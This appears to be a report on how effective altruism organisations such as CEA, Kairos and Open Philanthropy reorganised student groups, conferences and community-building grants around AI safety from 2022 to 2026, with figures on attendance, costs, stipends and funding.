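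The clubs needed some of the same support CEA gave EA groups, such as mentors, retreats and a website of advice. They also needed technical training for their members and a different way of describing themselves, both of which were new to CEA. Covarrubias saw CEA's public identity as a limitation too, because the project would need its own name, and its own reputation among people who worked on AI safety, to attract good organisers from outside EA's networks.

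CEA advertised for a co-founder in April 2024, according to the list of posts by its *Uni Groups Team*. The mentoring became the Fieldbuilder Support Program, whose first independent round took 35 organisers from 31 groups. In October 2024, *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) announced the organisation that would run the program. Kairos also took over the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), already in its fifth round.

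Open Philanthropy then divided its own funding for student groups in the same way. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would stop taking applications from EA groups at the end of the year and leave them to CEA. One organiser feared that without pay for part-time work, only students who could afford to volunteer would run EA groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy passed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos. It still thought as highly of student groups, but preferred to leave small grants to organisations that could give organisers more help.

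### What Kairos offers now

Student organisers apply to Kairos for the Pathfinder Fellowship, which provides mentoring and funding. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised groups about as much funding as they would have had from Open Philanthropy. Each group gets $500 to start with, and its organisers then draw up a budget with their mentor's help. A group without its own legal status spends the money through a card with a limit, so its organisers don't have to receive a grant in their own bank accounts. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. Kairos refers EA groups to CEA, so organisers now have to decide which kind of group they run before applying.

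SPAR gives people early in their careers some research experience. They work online with an established researcher on a three-month project in technical AI safety or governance, usually for five to 20 hours a week, so they can keep up a degree or a job, which would be hard during a full-time MATS fellowship.

Both programmes have grown quickly. In 2026 Kairos reported that Pathfinder had more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 35 in the first independent round of its predecessor, the Fieldbuilder Support Program. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos said many of the new applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones had also risen.

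Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years. It had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. It has taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of in-person workshops, and started a residency for people who can manage projects and organisations, because it believes the field now needs them more than it needs researchers. It also plans an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising candidates. One reader of these plans warned Kairos that it was trying to do too much at once.

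Evidence of Kairos's results is also still thin. Using an AI agent to search for past participants online, Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Staff checked each case by hand and counted only organisations they considered committed to AI safety, so 80 may be too low. But Kairos did not give the total number of past participants. It believes it deserves most of the credit for many of these careers, but it bases this partly on its own surveys.

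Kairos also believes that its most promising participants now start doing valuable work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. Partly for this reason, it is putting more effort into university groups, whereas Georgia Tech's organisers had decided a year earlier to spend less on recruiting undergraduates. The two decisions concern somewhat different students, because Kairos's estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants, some of whom have dropped out of university to work on AI safety.

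### CEA's principles-first policy

Zach Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024), published that August, he committed the organisation to promoting EA's general principles ahead of any one cause. One such principle is impartiality, which means helping those who need it most even if they live far away or have not been born yet. He presented the policy as a continuation of what CEA had always done, although long-serving staff disagreed about what "principles-first" meant.

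The policy applies to each of CEA's main programmes. Its groups team supports groups whose members favour different causes. CEA chooses conference attendees partly for how well they understand and apply EA's principles. Moderators of the EA Forum, CEA's discussion site, do not accept or reject posts according to cause. Robinson still expected AI safety to continue to receive the most attention, and he personally ranked it well above other existential risks.

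Robinson's main argument was that people learn from others who share their values but have reached different conclusions. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining EA. Robinson was an example himself. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Robinson saw it as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. He changed his mind after joining Open Philanthropy, where the people he met who worried about AI were often vegans who gave away a tenth of their income.

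At MIT, far more students had come to AI safety directly than through EA, and Robinson accepted that some people find a specific problem more appealing than a set of principles. He thought both kinds of recruitment should exist, but that CEA should concentrate on recruiting through principles. This made it natural for CEA to give up its AI safety work. In its review of 2023–24, CEA described creating Kairos as part of its effort to stay focused on principles-first EA groups. But CEA had planned the split at least eight months before Robinson's announcement, which suggests that the policy did not cause it. The clubs already had good reasons to want an organisation without EA in its name.

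CEA's remaining groups were still not neutral between causes after the AI clubs moved to Kairos. In September 2024, a month after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended £240,000 for CEA's groups team, and Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) lists the grant under global catastrophic risks. A reader of Robinson's post argued that such funding affects who wants to work at CEA, and therefore which experts it listens to. The reader also thought a principles-first organisation should never judge organisers by the causes their members choose. Such a rule would have answered Banerjee more directly than any change to stipends.

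Robinson similarly worried that CEA might use a survey of invited leaders to justify giving more attention to existential risk, then invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and so get an even stronger result. He still would not set CEA's priorities by polling the whole community, because he considered community members to be CEA's team rather than its customers and thought some had studied the question much more carefully than others.

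Alongside the policy, CEA narrowed its services for student groups. In December 2024 it dropped its winter retreat for organisers and its summer internship to concentrate on mentoring, as it explained in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*. It paused grant payments to groups for June and July 2025, then resumed them. But CEA also resumed giving some universities special treatment. In summer 2024 it offered groups at eight American and two British universities tailored mentoring and a retreat where organisers planned their term. Two years after giving up its focus universities, CEA was advertising for someone to run a programme that closely resembled its earlier work with them.

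### The EA Infrastructure Fund makes a similar choice

The EA Infrastructure Fund had proposed much the same policy before Robinson did. Parikh and Zhang (2023), in *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, complained that the fund's purpose was unclear. Since the start of 2020 it had made 499 grants, worth about $18.9 million, for work including EA groups, podcasts, AI safety retreats and fundraising for global health. Its managers had to judge whether a career that helps people now was worth more than one aimed at the long-term future, which is hard to do while assessing a grant application.

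Under the plan, the fund would pay for research that compares causes, for communities built around EA's principles, and for tools that help people reason well. AI safety groups, animal welfare groups and student societies devoted to global health would have to seek funding elsewhere. Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund, thought EA had become too focused on recruitment and had done little lately to notice new problems. He particularly wanted to support EA groups at top universities "that aren't just funnelling people into long-termism or AIS [AI safety]".

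The change was hardest on global health projects. AI safety groups could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the same family of funds, and animal groups could apply to the Animal Welfare Fund, but the equivalent fund for global health was not taking applications. The plan was meant to keep EA broad, but it made recruitment into global health, one of EA's oldest causes, harder to fund. Someone at EA Funds agreed that this was the plan's most important short-term problem, but doubted that donors to the global health fund wanted their money spent on recruitment.

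The fund kept its new focus in 2024. In *Brief updates on EAIF*, it said that it expected many similarities with CEA's policy but was not bound by it. It became less independent when EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025. In spring 2026, EA Funds was looking for someone to lead the Infrastructure Fund and described what the fund should focus on as an open question.

### City and national chapters

CEA kept supporting city and national groups when it gave up the focus universities. Its Community Building Grants pay for professional organisers in selected places, and in the six months before the 2022 announcement CEA helped these groups with about ten rounds of hiring.

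City groups have a harder choice than student groups. A large university can have an EA group and an AI safety club, each with its own volunteers, but a city group may have only one or two paid staff who know everyone. Parikh and Zhang discussed a hypothetical application for $45,000 to run an EA group for professionals in an American technology hub. In their example, the Infrastructure Fund should pay for the group if it covered EA in general, and the Long-Term Future Fund should pay if it turned out to be mostly about AI safety, which could easily happen in such a place.

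The EA NYC organiser who criticised the 2023 working group on outreach wanted funders to ask established chapters to take on AI safety projects. In the comments on *Update on cause area focus working group*, she argued that CEA's events team would probably run a conference on existential risk better than a new organisation, and that a long-standing regional group would have similar advantages in its own area. Otherwise, she warned, "we are risking losing infrastructure that took years to develop". Another reader added that sudden changes in funding or branding hurt organisations with multi-year plans and make their staff fear for their jobs.

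Separate local organisations for AI safety have appeared since then. In January 2025, an EA Forum post that linked to Kairos's launch announcement invited people to register their interest in starting one for a city or country. The online directory *In-person AI safety communities* includes active groups in Toronto and Buenos Aires that focus mainly on AI safety. The directory doesn't show how many of its groups began as EA chapters, how many compete with one, or how many opened where EA had little presence. Kairos now plans to fund regional organisers who would each support several AI safety groups. That could create the parallel network that worried the New York organiser, unless Kairos hires people from the EA chapters.

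James Herbert of EA Netherlands helped write a post on coordinating AI safety work in the country, but the national organisation remained an EA group rather than becoming an AI safety group. In March 2026, Herbert and mariekedev (2026) reported in *EA Netherlands* on an introductory EA course and a record number of pledges to give to charity, as part of an application to renew the organisation's grant from CEA. The organisation has two staff.

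### Participation in EA groups since FTX

Herbert also gave the most specific figures on student groups after FTX. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, Leong (2024) asked organisers in February 2024 whether they had noticed a decline. Herbert replied that students at Dutch university groups had completed the introductory EA programme about 291 times in 2022 and about 212 times in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organisers had told him there was far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety ones.

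Longterm Wiki's summary of the exchange attributes part of the fall to FTX, but Herbert gave no cause. Chris Leong, who asked the question, said that student groups in Sydney had struggled largely because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic. Herbert's totals left out people who took AI Safety Fundamentals. Some of the 79 missing completions could therefore reflect students taking a course on AI instead, in which case AI safety gained some of the members that EA groups lost.

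CEA's programmes as a whole followed a similar path. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, engagement fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level, from casual contact to deep involvement, exceeding CEA's target of 7.5–10%. CEA hopes for much faster growth from 2027. These figures combine groups with conferences, online courses and the EA Forum, so student groups may have done better or worse than the total. Even if Dutch student groups had no further losses after 2023, they would need to grow by 37% to return to their 2022 level. EA Netherlands reported that completions of its own introductory course rose from 36 to 87 in 2025, but the university groups ran separate courses.

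The number of organisers is another rough measure. CEA's accelerator trained 208 in 2022. In 2024 the merged programme trained 189, from 34 countries, even though it was also open to experienced groups. Part of the drop may be because CEA decided to be more selective about whom it trained after FTX collapsed. In autumn 2024 it accepted 97 organisers of EA groups, while Kairos now supports more than 100 organisers of AI safety groups each semester.

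## EA Global and the conference on catastrophic risks

CEA handed its AI safety clubs to Kairos in 2024 but kept running EA Global, where people from all of EA's causes meet. In February that year, it had tried devoting one of these conferences entirely to catastrophic risks.

### A weekend of one-to-one meetings

Applicants to EA Global fill in a short form about their work or plans, and staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) try to answer within two weeks. According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, CEA mainly wants people who understand EA's core ideas well and already act on them. It sometimes admits people who are less invested in EA if their profession or studies would make them useful to other attendees. A ticket normally costs $500, but students and job seekers can ask for a free one. People still exploring EA may do better at an EAGx or a one-day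 EA Summit.

A week or two before the conference, Nadia gets access to Swapcard, an app where attendees describe their work, what they want to talk about and what help they can offer. She looks through the profiles and requests meetings, often half an hour long. The conference also has talks, but many people spend most of the weekend in these meetings. When CEA cut a stage from its 2024 Boston conference, only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey about having too few talks and workshops.

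Employers come to recruit, and can use an organisation fair and the app's jobs board. Thirty-one organisations took part in the career fair at EAGxBerkeley, a regional conference held in Oakland in December 2022. Karolina Sarek, who co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, has met people at EA Global who later started charities through that organisation's programme.

### Connections and what they cost

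CEA counts connections to judge its conferences. A connection is someone an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reading a draft blog post. CEA calls a connection impactful if it might help the attendee do useful work sooner, for example by leading to a job. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* reports about 27,000 connections at the three 2024 conferences, about 11,500 of them impactful. That is roughly nine connections per attendee, including four impactful ones.

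Attendees estimate these numbers just after the conference, when they can only guess which connections will matter. CEA surveys them again three or four months later, but only 5–10% reply.

The other main measure is cost per attendee. EA Global in London cost £1.95 million in 2023, including £1.27 million for the venue and catering. Few venues can hold 1,500 people, and most of those that can require organizers to buy the venue's catering. The Boston venue charged $8 for a cup of tea. CEA then negotiated harder, found cheaper venues and served fewer meals. Its average cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, or from $1,900 to $1,300 after subtracting what attendees paid.

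One critic suggested hiring a London pub for an evening instead. About 100 people could meet there for $2,000 in total, at 1% of EA Global's cost per person, and he thought they would get more than 1% of the benefit. Someone replied that the pub would have a tenth of the people for a tenth of the time. If connections grow with the time available and the square of attendance, the pub would produce a thousandth of the connections for a thousandth of the money, which is no better value. But a third reader pointed out that a larger crowd does not give anyone more half-hour slots. If connections grow only in proportion to attendance, the pub would produce a hundredth of the connections and be ten times better value.

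CEA's own figures raise a similar doubt. In 2024 an EAGx cost about $580 per attendee after ticket income, less than half as much as EA Global, yet attendees also made about nine connections there and were slightly more likely to recommend it. CEA's best defence is that some connections are more valuable than others. Experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people, and someone with an unusual specialism may need a large international conference to find a collaborator. The manager of EA Global in 2023 admitted that if CEA cared only about connections per dollar, it might hold all its events online, but he thought people were much less likely to change careers after an online event.

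### Why CEA tried a specialised conference

The eight members of the 2023 working group on outreach rated the proposal to replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential risk or AI risk at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and nobody gave it less than seven. *Update on cause area focus working group* attributes this agreement mainly to what CEA could learn from trying it. Members disagreed more about whether the change should be permanent, and five of the eight opposed making every conference cause-specific. Invitees to the Meta Coordination Forum also opposed replacing all three annual conferences, rating the idea at 3.13 out of 7.

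Later in 2023, CEA announced that its next conference in the San Francisco Bay Area would cover only global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale. CEA chose this category over the narrower one of existential risk partly because nuclear war might not threaten humanity's whole future. Most of CEA's funding came from donors who prioritized catastrophic risks, notably Open Philanthropy, and they were keen on the experiment. CEA's events staff, most of whom leaned towards the same causes, were keen on it too. CEA also said that its Bay Area conferences already attracted mostly people interested in catastrophic risks, especially AI. People working on other causes had found few colleagues there, and CEA wanted them to know what to expect.

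CEA kept the EA Global name because a new brand would have needed its own application system, which seemed excessive for a trial, and because it doubted that many people outside EA thought of catastrophic risks as a single field. It believed that a conference on AI safety alone would attract more new people, but its events staff were not AI experts and would have needed a partner. The experiment therefore changed the programme much more than the audience. One of the main arguments for separating AI safety from EA had been that an AI conference without the EA name would reach people who avoided EA, and the experiment could not test this.

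CEA already knew that the name put some people off. When readers asked why CEA preferred Boston to Washington for its East Coast conference, a staff member replied that some people working in Washington feared an EA Global there would draw unwanted attention to their work.

The head of another community-building organisation thought the plan undermined an EA open to every cause, and that CEA should leave specialised conferences to others. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go further. He saw EA Global as three or four barely related conferences in one building. He learned little there from talking to people who worked on AI, and he stuck to other animal advocates. Someone else hoped a separate AI conference would leave more room for other causes at the ordinary conferences.

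### February 2024 in the Bay Area

The conference took place from 2 to 4 February 2024 and had 820 attendees. CEA used the same admissions process for all its 2024 EA Globals, so a malaria researcher it accepted could still register for the Bay Area conference, although CEA warned that the event would probably be less useful to her.

All the sessions dealt with catastrophic risks or with work that might reduce them, such as policy and community building. They included a talk on preventing engineered pandemics, a talk on AI systems that might deceive their developers, and a panel on communicating about catastrophic risks. CEA's report on the conference did not break down the programme by risk, but some attendees complained that AI had crowded out other risks.

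CEA compared the feedback with that from its 2023 conferences:

| Average per respondent | Catastrophic risks, 2024 | Bay Area, 2023 | All three EA Globals, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood to recommend (0–10) | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| Impactful connections | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |
| Meetings booked in the app | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |

People booked more meetings but made fewer connections than in 2023. About 46% of the connections were impactful, compared with 42% the year before, so the specialised audience may have made meetings slightly more useful. But only 184 people answered the survey, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

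Respondents gave a clearer answer when CEA asked them to compare the conference with an ordinary EA Global. Roughly 37% found it more valuable, 34% about the same and 9% less valuable, while the other 20% had never attended an EA Global. This is good evidence that the format suited those who came, but the survey didn't cover people who stayed away because the programme ignored their cause.

The theme brought in few new people. About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come to an ordinary EA Global instead, and around half put the chance at 90% or more. A couple of first-time attendees with at least 15 years' work experience said they had come because of the theme. CEA acknowledged that the theme might also have put off similar people from other causes.

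Some attendees later reported what the conference had led to. A law professor met a state legislator, and the two began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. Someone else met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship and became a fellow there. Another attendee applied for several jobs after talking to people at AI safety organisations, and a small organisation that recruits for the field eventually offered them a job as chief operating officer. They also pledged at the conference to give a tenth of their income to charity. CEA chose these stories, but the last one at least shows that someone could attend a conference on catastrophic risks and still take up EA's older practice of giving.

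One attendee held more than 25 one-to-one meetings there and at a related summit, mostly with senior managers and researchers. They told him that talking directly about AI safety now attracted more people than talking about EA. He also heard that so many junior people had joined the field that it might need mentors and managers more than new recruits. Specialised conferences may help more with that problem, because they bring newcomers together with people who could supervise them.

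### Why CEA did not repeat it

In late 2024 CEA announced that the next Bay Area conference, in February 2025, would again cover every cause. It made the change because of its principles-first policy and because a large majority of the 2024 attendees would have come even if that conference had not focused on catastrophic risks.

The survey results did not clearly favour either format. The second reason would have been decisive if the purpose had been to attract new people. But four times as many respondents found the conference more valuable than an ordinary EA Global as found it less valuable, and CEA could have repeated it for that reason. The policy probably mattered more. CEA did not cite cost as a reason, although the conference cost about $1,900 per attendee, well above the average for the year. The high cost was probably due to the Bay Area's expensive venues rather than the theme.

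CEA continued to run a smaller event on the same subject, the Summit on Existential Security, for researchers, funders and decision-makers already established in the field. Attendance grew from 168 in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and CEA planned another summit for 2025. People at Nadia's stage went back to conferences covering every cause.

### Attendance and AI content since 2024

The three conferences in 2024 had 2,870 attendees in total, including about 1,400 in London. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 2,294 for that year because it counts people who attended more than one conference only once. By that count, attendance rose 28% to 2,943 in 2025. Li, McCurdy and colleagues attribute part of the increase to moving the East Coast conference from Boston to New York and to sending more emails.

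Li and colleagues also say that CEA did not change its admissions bar. But in late 2024, CEA said it had adjusted the bar to admit people who had not yet engaged deeply with EA but had skills the community lacked. CEA may regard this as a different standard rather than a lower one, though some of the growth could have come from people it would previously have turned away.

EA Global London in June 2025 was the largest EA Global so far, with 1,596 attendees. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), by Robert Harling, who runs the conferences, puts the cost after ticket income at about $850 per attendee, the lowest in several years. More than 400 people came to the closing session, where William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed how EA relates to AI safety. Other sessions included a panel on insect farming and a talk on a model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious.

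It is hard to say whether the share of AI content at EA Global has risen. For the London conference in 2024, CEA expected about half the content to be about AI and other catastrophic risks, and most attendees to work on them. This is the closest available figure, but it was a plan, and it groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It suggests that an ordinary EA Global already devoted about half its content to the subjects of the specialised conference.

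In 2026 CEA scheduled conferences in San Francisco in February and London in May, and Longterm Wiki lists another in New York in October. AI researchers still find them useful. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group, sent eight people to London, where they met staff from the research organisation Epoch, the British government's AI safety institute and the World Bank. They would have been less likely to meet World Bank staff at a conference on AI safety alone.

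### AI safety conferences without the EA name

Students interested in AI safety can now attend other events. The Technical AI Safety Conference, organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research, met in Oxford in May 2026 for the third year running. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* describes it as a free, one-day event that welcomes people without research experience. The Australian AI Safety Forum scheduled two days of talks, workshops and networking in Sydney that July, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *Upcoming events*. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *News & Events* lists an annual meeting for October 2026.

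Students can meet researchers at these events without having to show that they understand EA. But the events are much shorter than EA Global, and a day of talks leaves little time for the many one-to-one meetings that are central to EA Global.

The new AI Horizons Forum has aims much closer to EA Global's. It is meant to bring together people already in AI safety and help the main organisations find staff, and it encourages applications from people with relevant skills who are ready to move into the field. It offers some travel support. Its speakers include MacAskill and Amy Labenz, who directs CEA's events.

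CEA has not given up on AI events either. By August 2025, six months after EA Global in the Bay Area had gone back to covering every cause, CEA had an "AI Events Program Lead". *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) lists Ollie Rodriguez, who had helped run the conferences since 2021, in that role.

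## Open Philanthropy's grants for community building

Open Philanthropy was keen for CEA to try a conference on catastrophic risks. It also paid for much of the rest of the recruitment system through one small team, which has had three names since 2022 and now divides its work between two funds. Some of the team's changes affected which groups could get money, while others mostly relabeled the same grants.

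### From $17 million to more than $100 million

Claire Zabel took over this work in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had done it part-time and later helped run the FTX Future Fund. By March 2022, she and three colleagues, Asya Bergal, Eli Rose and Bastian Stern, made up the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. In her update that month, Zabel said the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. It had already committed more than $65 million in 2022, partly because of a few unusually large grants. She expected to double the team's giving several more times if she could hire enough good grantmakers.

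Open Philanthropy later put the 2022 total at over $100 million across hundreds of grants, and said this was more than double the previous year's total. Double Zabel's figure for 2021 is at least $120 million, so either "over $100 million" was a cautious description or the two totals were counted differently. By either count, the team's budget had grown at least fivefold in three years.

Zabel warned against judging the team by this growth because she thought the best tenth of its grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

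### Spending money to save time

For years, Zabel's main job had been to decide whether each project cleared the bar, meaning it would do more good than the least valuable grant Open Philanthropy would otherwise make. By 2022 she thought more evaluation would rarely change her decision. She had assessed the main grantees several times, and she learned much less from a fifth assessment than from the first. The team's research suggested that the grantees were recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate. Donors also had more money for longtermist work, which lowered the bar.

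Her team therefore spent less time evaluating projects and more time creating programmes people could apply to. It invited applications for outreach projects, new university courses, early-career support and undergraduate scholarships. She believed suitable people were scarcer than money, so she judged these programmes mainly by how much useful work they would produce per hour of committed people's time.

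She compared the scholarships with 80,000 Hours' career advice. Each career change that came from advice took a moderate amount of money and many hours of an adviser's time. Each one that came from a scholarship took much more money, but no adviser's time and only some of a grantmaker's. Scholarships therefore took less time from people already working on longtermist projects.

A reader asked whether the scholarships would have failed an ordinary test of cost-effectiveness. Zabel replied that they passed, because 80,000 Hours could not usefully absorb all the money available. She thought the difference between impact per dollar and impact per hour mattered more for people choosing what to do. For example, mentoring a few students on a low salary may achieve more per dollar, but the same person might achieve more per hour by setting up a large advertising campaign for a good article.

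This reasoning depended on money staying plentiful, and FTX failed eight months later. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) said it was considering more opportunities than the year before in a field with less total funding. Its staff were still short of time and had turned down promising proposals they could not investigate. They also thought they were probably misdirecting tens of millions of dollars that they could have spent better with more time. They pointed out that an investigation that stops a worthless $200,000 grant helps as much as a new $200,000 donation. Careful evaluation had become more valuable than Zabel had judged it in 2022.

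Zabel acknowledged that she had hired too slowly, asked grantees for too much information, and not argued hard enough for promising projects with little evidence behind them. She believed the team had made disappointing grants much more often than it had missed good ones. She thought actively harmful grants and badly missed opportunities were both rare, and about equally so.

Her biggest worry for the future was measurability bias, a preference for projects with impressive numbers or prestigious names. On careful reflection, she slightly preferred helping a few exceptionally promising people to reaching a large audience. She expected the bias to get worse as the team grew, because she would have to rely more on figures and less on her own knowledge of each project. A funder could, for example, give too much weight to BlueDot's 10,000 graduates or the 6,000 applications to SPAR.

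Zabel also distrusted her own reaction to pessimistic views of AI. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had told her that catastrophe was very likely and that most plans to prevent it had little chance of working. Much of this made sense to her, but it frightened her and made her own work seem less useful, and she suspected this led her to underestimate the danger. One reader worried that a funder who wants grantees to share its aims may rely on their reputation within a small community because checking a stranger takes longer. Zabel agreed that the team had to watch for this.

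### What the University Organizer Fellowship paid

In summer 2022 the team launched the University Organizer Fellowship, one of the two programmes to which CEA referred student organisers who wanted to be paid. In the United States, Open Philanthropy offered undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 for a full-time year and other organisers $60,000 to $95,000. Undergraduates in Britain could get £31,800 to £47,800. Part-time organisers received a share of these amounts. A group could also ask for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

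Suppose Nadia, the imagined student, ran a group at an American university for ten hours a week over 30 weeks. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the range for undergraduates works out to $22.50 to $40 an hour, so she would receive between $6,750 and $12,000 for work that volunteers do in most student societies.

Bergal and Zabel reported that by August the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated. Bergal cared most about whether organisers were open-minded and understood their group's subject. She worried more about ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the subject than about unambitious ones, because the ambitious ones could misrepresent important ideas to more students. She was less strict in places far from any EA hub, where a better organiser was unlikely to appear soon.

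To explain the pay, Zabel gave a hypothetical example in which raising an organiser's rate from $20 to $35 an hour made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. The median group in her example had perhaps less than half as many strong members. For an organiser working 300 hours a year, the raise would cost $4,500, or about $90,000 for each additional very strong group. Zabel was confident that such an effect would be worth the money but not that higher pay would produce it, and she called the fellowship an experiment.

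The fellowship also made it easier for organisers to leave EA, because it offered the same pay to groups focused on AI safety, existential risk, rationality or forecasting.

Zabel hoped that some organisers would start such groups. She thought most people in longtermist work had come to it through EA's philosophy and had therefore built a recruitment path like their own. In her view, people who first encountered a convincing case about AI risk without that background would probably never design such a path and would simply tell the relevant people about AI. Like Jeyapragasan, she also expected students to accept paid organisers more readily in an AI safety group, although the terms were the same for both kinds of group.

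The fellowship cost little by the team's standards. Open Philanthropy's page *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $6.8 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, for groups in more than 100 places. An earlier version, updated in April 2024, listed $5.9 million. Both figures combine grants to EA and AI safety groups, though nearly all the money for groups outside EA went to AI safety.

### Why the pay for undergraduates ended

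When Open Philanthropy handed its EA groups to CEA at the end of 2024, it also stopped offering stipends to undergraduates, whatever their group's focus. Rose called this a difficult decision. In the team's surveys, organisers said that stipends had increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness to a "substantive" but not enormous degree. Many also said that other students viewed the payments mildly or moderately negatively, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the payments. Rose thought organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain without also having to explain why they were paid.

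Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that it was wasteful to give up cost-effective grants to look frugal. He imagined an organiser having to tell new members that the club's principles favoured paying her, but that the funder had decided they would not understand. Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy had not compromised any principle if it had counted the effect on the club's reputation when judging what did the most good. A third pointed out that paid organisers may work harder without being worth the cost, especially if the payments make a club less attractive to altruistic students. The surveys could not settle this because they asked organisers about their own work, not whether stipends had brought in more members.

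The new terms slightly favoured AI safety groups. From January 2025, Open Philanthropy still offered graduate students typically $25 to $32 an hour to run groups on catastrophic risks. Graduate students who ran EA groups had to apply to CEA, which had already stopped guaranteeing stipends to new organisers. Open Philanthropy also continued to pay non-students to work full-time on student groups that were not about EA. Kairos took over the AI safety groups that July and planned to keep broadly the same standard for choosing organisers.

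### A smaller share for EA, and a new name

By 2023 Zabel's team was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). *Update on cause area focus working group* said the team expected to spend a larger share on field-building for particular longtermist causes and a smaller share on EA. The team still planned to invest meaningfully in EA and had not decided how large the shift should be.

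That shift had begun before the working group met, and the group mostly confirmed it. Seven of its eight members agreed that Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building generously and give weight to what it would learn from those grants; the eighth was neutral.

For this team, "cause-specific" mostly meant AI safety. The team's money came from the longtermist budget, so the change could not have helped a society for students interested in malaria. In its job advertisement that autumn, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to support young fields, "particularly AI safety", because it thought AI could transform the world within years or decades.

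The same advertisement, from September 2023, called the team Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building and gave its former name in a footnote, without explaining the change. The larger Longtermism team, of which it was part, had also been renamed Global Catastrophic Risks. Neither new name included EA or longtermism, but 80,000 Hours, CEA and Lightcone were still among the main grantees. The rebalancing towards AI safety was a real change, and it had begun before the renaming.

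Zabel stopped leading the team in early 2024, after more than five years. Berger said in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that for the past year she had been looking for a chance to step back. Rose replaced her, at first temporarily.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's published grants can be used to check how much of the team's money went to EA before the rebalancing. The table sorts 44 of the team's grants from 2022, worth $72.5 million in total. A grant counts as EA-framed if its title mentions effective altruism or it went to Effective Ventures or one of its projects, such as CEA and 80,000 Hours. A grant counts as AI-specific if it mainly paid to recruit or train people for AI safety.

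| Kind of grant, 2022 | Amount | Share | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-framed | $43.2 million | 60% | Effective Ventures, general support, $11.4 million |
| AI-specific | $2.0 million | 3% | BlueDot Impact, general support, $2.0 million |
| Other or mixed | $27.3 million | 38% | Atlas Fellowship, scholarships and summer programme, $5.0 million |

The AI share is small partly because Open Philanthropy listed some grants for AI-specific recruitment and training under its separate programme on risks from AI. These included four grants for MATS, totalling $5.1 million, an office for the Harvard AI safety club and a few smaller training projects. With these included, AI-specific recruitment and training received about $7.7 million in 2022, compared with $43.2 million for EA-framed work. These figures also don't account for money that later changed purpose. The EA Infrastructure Fund,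 for example, counts as EA-framed but spent some of its money on AI safety retreats.

A full comparison with recent years is not possible because the public database may lack as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, according to a comment on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data*. But two of the later grants are large enough to show the direction of change. BlueDot's latest three-year grant and Kairos's two-year grant total about $33.5 million a year, more than four times all the spending counted as AI-specific in 2022, although BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. EA-framed spending may have grown too, so these grants do not show how far its share has fallen.

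In spring 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reported more than 1,080 grants and $350 million since the team's work began, and a later version reported 1,270 grants and $440 million. Neither version broke these totals down by type of grant.

### Separate budgets for longtermism and global health

Open Philanthropy had divided its grantmaking between two chief executives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, oversaw longtermist work, including the growth of EA. Alexander Berger oversaw global health, farm animal welfare and other causes where results usually appear sooner. When it announced the arrangement, Open Philanthropy said that Berger's side gave more weight to evidence and track records, and tended to judge grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing. The longtermist side judged them by how much they raised the chance of a very good long-term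 future, which might not be clear for decades. Berger's side took the name Global Health and Wellbeing because "near-termist" wrongly suggested that it did not value future generations.

For several years, only the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy had a team for building the EA community. Berger's side launched its own programme in July 2022, originally called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing). The programme funds projects that help people use their donations and careers to improve human and animal lives, according to *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025).

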